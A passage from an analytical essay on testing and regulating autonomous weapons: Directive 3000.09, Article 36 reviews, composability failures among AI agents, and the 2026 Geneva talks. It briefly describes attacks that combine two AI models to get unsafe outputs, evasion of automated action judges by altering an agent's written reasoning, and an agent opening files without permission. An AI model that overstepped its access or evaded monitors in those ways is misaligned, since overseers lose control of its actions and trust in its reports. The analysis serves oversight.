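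Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review but must still be tested. They include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. A new system with the same role as Phalanx or Patriot could therefore skip the senior review, although the best-documented accidents in this field involved those two systems.

A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels. If the patrol boat had a self-defence mode, it might qualify, but only if its design let an operator step in before the damage became unacceptable. An operator cannot do that while a headland blocks the radio. Whether the boat needs senior approval may therefore depend on how its self-defence mode interacts with its response to a lost link.

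The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the testing requirements.

### What operators must understand

The directive requires a weapon's controls to distinguish clearly between the operator's actions and the system's, show the system's status, and make functions easy to switch on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained, and must periodically review the training so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions.

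These requirements are sensible, but a display could meet them for each function separately. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, a screen that showed "automatic" for the engagement mode and "standby" for the launchers would have been accurate and easy to read, but it would not have warned the director that switching the launchers to "ready" could launch a missile. To give that warning, the display would have to show what a command would do in the current combination of modes.

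### Retesting after a change

The retesting rules come closer to addressing how functions combine. After a weapon's first operational tests, any change to it requires enough testing to show that critical safety features still work. Testers must identify any new operating states, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, can order further tests of each one. Changes to the "state transition matrix", which describes how the system can move from one state to another, may require new operational tests of the whole system.

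The amount of testing this requires depends on what counts as a state. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". Suppose engineers add a sixth function with four modes to the patrol boat. If they list each function's modes separately, and treat "off" as the same as not having the function, the new function adds three states. If they list the joint modes of all the functions, it adds 3,072. Both lists fit the definition, but only the second includes combinations of modes across functions.

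Small changes could also go unnoticed. Suppose the boat had originally returned to harbour at nine knots after losing its link, and an engineer lowered the speed to six to save fuel. The trawler, which travels at eight knots, would now catch up instead of falling behind, then follow the boat and end up with the boat's gun aimed at it. A check of the safety features would find nothing wrong, because the boat would still avoid collisions and need permission to fire.

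A weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. Few people would consider a lower cruising speed a substantial difference.

The directive also requires proof that testers can reprogram a weapon's autonomy quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This is useful after an accident, but every correction can also affect other functions. A team that can rewrite the software in a day but needs a month to retest the whole boat will be under pressure to test only the part it rewrote.

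### The directive's status in 2026

The directive was still in force in the summer of 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee voted in June to write the directive's review process into law as part of the annual defence bill. Until Congress enacts that provision, the Pentagon can change the directive on its own. In July, Tan argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the definitions need updating because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

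The Senate draft would add requirements, including a way for people to stop the weapon, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would help investigators trace a wrong label through the functions that used it.

The draft would also create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which may be its most useful provision for studying interactions. With a proper record of Patriot's near misses in 1991, investigators might have seen the pattern before anyone died.

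The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a version of the defence bill dated 8 December, includes a section on autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels. The Senate's framework for autonomous weapons does not appear in the section headings of the part on research and testing, though it could appear elsewhere in the bill.

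### Manuals and British rules

Directive 3000.09 leaves the details of testing AI to other documents and makes the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for guidance. In April 2024, that officer's office published *Systems Integration Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Capabilities*, a guide to testing AI after it is integrated into a larger system. Richard and colleagues cite the guide to support the point that an assembled system can behave in ways nobody can trace to a single component. Pentagon manual 5000.101, issued in December 2024, covers operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

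The separate integration guide is a good sign because it treats joining components as something to test in its own right. But a guide is weaker than a requirement with a pass mark, and the directive sets no pass mark for emergent behaviour.

Britain's main rule is the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which covers AI across the armed forces, in weapons and elsewhere. It turns the ministry's ethical principles into duties for project teams. Two of those principles are that the relevant people must understand an AI system and that the system must be demonstrably reliable.

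A rule about AI covers some things the American directive leaves out, such as planning software and unarmed drones, but it may not cover a weapon that uses no AI. The patrol boat's lost-link function is a timer, and its classifier could use rules written by engineers. The trawler's crew would be in the same danger whichever technique had changed the label. Conn and colleagues make a similar point about anti-personnel mines, which are harmful automatic weapons without AI.

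### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies to a much wider range of weapons. A country that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The protocol binds Britain. The United States never ratified it but requires its own legal reviews. Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary review before formal development and a complete review before fielding.

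Lawyers reviewing a weapon need to know what it will do. For example, the law of war prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target, so the lawyers need to know how often an autonomous weapon would attack something else. If engineers tested the classifier and the navigation separately, the lawyers will have a figure for each but none for the two together. Separate figures can be very misleading, as in the earlier example of face recognition on a roaming drone, where the same error rate produced 100 times as many false matches.

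Article 36 does not specify how to test a weapon, and countries need not publish their reviews. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol bases the review on a weapon's normal or expected use. This is reasonable because any weapon can be misused, but it makes the review less likely to cover outcomes that nobody expected.

It is also unclear when a modified weapon counts as new. A software update that lets a stationary gun roam probably should count, but the lower return speed on the patrol boat almost certainly would not. In 2003, commanders created Patriot's dangerous combination of modes by giving an order, without changing the weapon. A legal review before fielding could not have examined that order, because nobody had thought of it.

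### What 240 test practices assume

Rules like these are useful only if the tests they require support conclusions about how the weapon will behave in service. In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined whether tests can do this for AI agents in command and control, the work of planning operations and directing forces. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, had announced one such system, Agent Network, in June. The system is to scan intelligence continuously and give commanders options, and the department promised rigorous testing and oversight.

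The researchers collected 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They found eight assumptions that are less reliable for AI agents. One is that the system stays the same between tests unless somebody declares a change, which is untrue of an agent with a memory. Another, which they call composability, is that evidence about the parts remains valid after the parts are integrated.

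Composability is what makes testing in stages economical. Engineers test each component, then test only what is new when they join the components together. This works under two conditions:

- A component must behave in the assembly much as it did alone, so that engineers can explain any differences.
- Engineers must be able to work out the behaviour of the whole from the components and their specified interactions.

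With AI agents, both conditions are doubtful. Before building two conventional components, engineers usually specify the format and meaning of the data that will pass between them, but the messages that agents compose for one another have no such specification. A tester who examines one agent alone cannot supply the messages another agent would send it, and no document lists all the ways the two can affect each other.

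Richard and colleagues describe four pathways by which the assumption fails. The table adds the closest equivalent on the patrol boat.

| Pathway | Among AI agents | On the patrol boat |
|---|---|---|
| Emergence | The group does something that nobody can trace to one agent | The gun points at a trawler although every function meets its own test |
| Joint inconsistency | Supply, strike and intelligence plans are each sound but assume different positions and timings | Route planning and collision avoidance steer in opposite directions |
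| Propagation | An error gains authority as each agent repeats it | A wrong label makes the gun turn |
| Configuration | The same agents perform differently when connected in another way | Giving collision avoidance priority on the computer leaves the camera images unused |

In an experiment they cite, an attacker obtained unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time from each of two AI models alone, but 43% of the time by combining them. If each model had a 3% chance of producing an unsafe output and combining them added no risk, at least one would do so about 6% of the time. The attacker was trying to make the combination fail, so the 43% doesn't measure how often it would fail in ordinary use. But the result does show that good safety scores for two separate models can be a very poor guide to the safety of the pair.

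Testing the whole assembly instead of its parts is only a partial remedy, because there are again too many combinations to test and the results vary by chance.

The review covers agents built on language models and leaves out rule-based systems and older forms of machine learning. Its main explanation, that agents compose their messages as they run, does not apply to a rudder command. Yet the patrol boat has an equivalent of every pathway, and the four driving features in SafeDrive conflicted even though engineers had specified every connection between them. The assumption is therefore weaker for conventional systems than the review suggests.

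The researchers acknowledge other limits in the evidence. They could not see classified test programmes, and public documents tend to leave out the informal skills of experienced testers. They inferred most of the weaknesses by comparing test methods with the properties of agents, and ran no trials of their own.

### Narrower claims that tests could support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that such a system will behave acceptably. They think it could support narrower claims if the methods mature.

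One possible conclusion is that the system is acceptable for a stated role under stated conditions, such as suggesting supply routes in a particular theatre. Developers of self-driving cars similarly limit a car to certain roads, speeds and weather. Limiting a system this way is harder in war, because an enemy can change the conditions.

Testers could also claim to recognise a bad course of action even when its result looks fine. They would have to check each step the agent takes, including which tools it uses and in what order. An agent might produce a good plan after reading a file it had no permission to open. Programs that judge these steps automatically still make too many mistakes to be used to certify a system. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judging program's false positive rate by up to 90%.

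A third claim is that software checks the most serious actions against fixed rules before they take effect. Like a run-time monitor, this check has the weakness that somebody has to turn the mission's aims into rules precise enough to enforce.

Testers could measure how much results vary when they run the same task repeatedly from the same starting memory. This range would help them tell ordinary variation from a real change in behaviour.

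All four could apply to a drone boat. A navy might be able to show that the patrol boat is acceptable in open water with a working link and fewer than five vessels nearby, even if it could not show this for a crowded harbour. The present design sends the boat to the harbour when the link fails, so the navy would then need a reliable way to keep it out.

The researchers also propose that test evidence expire, that a named person be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and that adding or replacing an agent reopen the approval of the whole group. This goes further than Directive 3000.09, which mostly requires retesting after somebody makes a change. The directive does require monitoring of data and use, but an agent can also change through its stored memory of past work.

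The reviews did not assess how well people can supervise such systems. This is a large omission, since both the directive and the Senate draft rely on human judgement. The reviews suggest recording how often operators reject a recommendation and why. If operators approve nearly everything, the system may be very good, or the operators may have stopped checking.

### Who will do the testing

Under Directive 3000.09, the independent test office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and can order new tests after a change. The Senate draft would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt.

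In a May 2025 memo, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46, saying that much of its work duplicated that of others. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds.

These cuts leave fewer outsiders to read a test plan and notice what it omits, though they may not reduce testing hours at sea, because the armed services run most of the tests themselves. The loss of outside review matters especially for interactions between functions from different suppliers or programmes. Each programme has a reason to test its own product, but there may be nobody with a reason to test the combination. A smaller office could still review plans well if it concentrated on a few risky systems, but it would also need staff to decide which systems are risky.

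There is good reason to test faster. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reported in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* of June 2025 that major weapon programmes were expected to take almost 12 years to deliver even an initial capability. Software on a drone boat may change several times a year. If each change had to wait months for a place on a test range, crews would keep using versions with known faults.

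Congress appears to want more places to test as well as quicker procedures. The House bill has sections on regional test hubs, a shared repository for testing, corridors where the services can fly small drones, and an alternative test process for selected programmes. More hubs and corridors would ease the shortage of live tests. Their value for studying interactions would depend on what programmes test there, because even many hours of testing drones that each fly alone would provide very little evidence about combinations.

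### Regulating capabilities or weapons

Governments also disagree about what international rules should cover. Conn and colleagues would start with individual capabilities, as in their proposed database. They point out that people usually classify weapons by what they fire, how they deliver it or their purpose, and autonomy is none of these. Engineers can add it to almost any weapon. Many definitions of autonomous weapons also include existing systems that governments already consider legal, so negotiators can spend years arguing about where the category begins.

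A rule for autonomous weapons can also miss other dangerous systems, such as software that recommends targets, which may lead to many more civilian deaths even though a person approves every attack. Conn and colleagues would instead trace responsibility for each capability through the weapon's life, as air-accident investigators do when they look beyond the pilot to the designers, manufacturers and regulators. This approach helps address interactions because developers have to examine and describe how the weapon's functions affect one another.

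The ICRC wants rules specific to autonomous weapons. In its 2021 position, it called for a ban on those that target people and those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it recommended effective human supervision and limits on the kinds of target, the duration and area of an attack, and the situations in which forces may use the weapons.

Its best argument is that people near a weapon are affected by what the whole weapon does, so a good record for each part is no help to them. A limit on the whole weapon also works when nobody knows which functions will interact. Suppose an undiscovered combination causes a wrong attack once every 1,000 hours that a weapon is free to fire. If each mission lasts 24 hours, the risk is about 2.4% per mission. A two-hour limit cuts that to 0.2%, even though engineers still don't know the cause.

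The ban on unpredictable weapons addresses interactions more directly, but someone has to decide how predictable a weapon must be. A weapon can be predictable in open water but unpredictable in a harbour, and testing its parts separately may make it look predictable everywhere. To apply the ban fairly, governments would need the kind of evidence about combinations of functions that Conn and colleagues want developers to record.

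Both approaches have gaps when applied to the patrol boat. Because the boat needs an operator's permission to fire, rules for autonomous weapons might not apply to it, even when it points a gun at a fishing crew. A capability record would apply, but five separate records could each be accurate and still omit the three-way combination that changed the trawler's label.

Limits on the whole weapon therefore seem to protect better against interactions that nobody has found, though capability records are more useful for finding interactions in the first place. Governments could adopt both. If they can agree on only one for weapons that fire without permission, the limits look more valuable because they do not depend on developers having thought of the right combination.

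### The Geneva decision

On 21 November 2026, governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed to develop new rules on autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules quickly, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws called the result disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

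ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, was bleaker, saying that the effort had stalled without a firm commitment. The two reports differ mainly in emphasis. A deadline for a text is progress after many years of debate, but governments could meet it with a text that imposes no obligations.

Whether the rules cover individual capabilities or whole weapons will affect what negotiators can ask governments to prove. Outsiders can sometimes see whether a weapon stayed within a time limit or a boundary. To check that its effects are predictable, they would need test results for its functions in combination, which developers are likely to keep secret.
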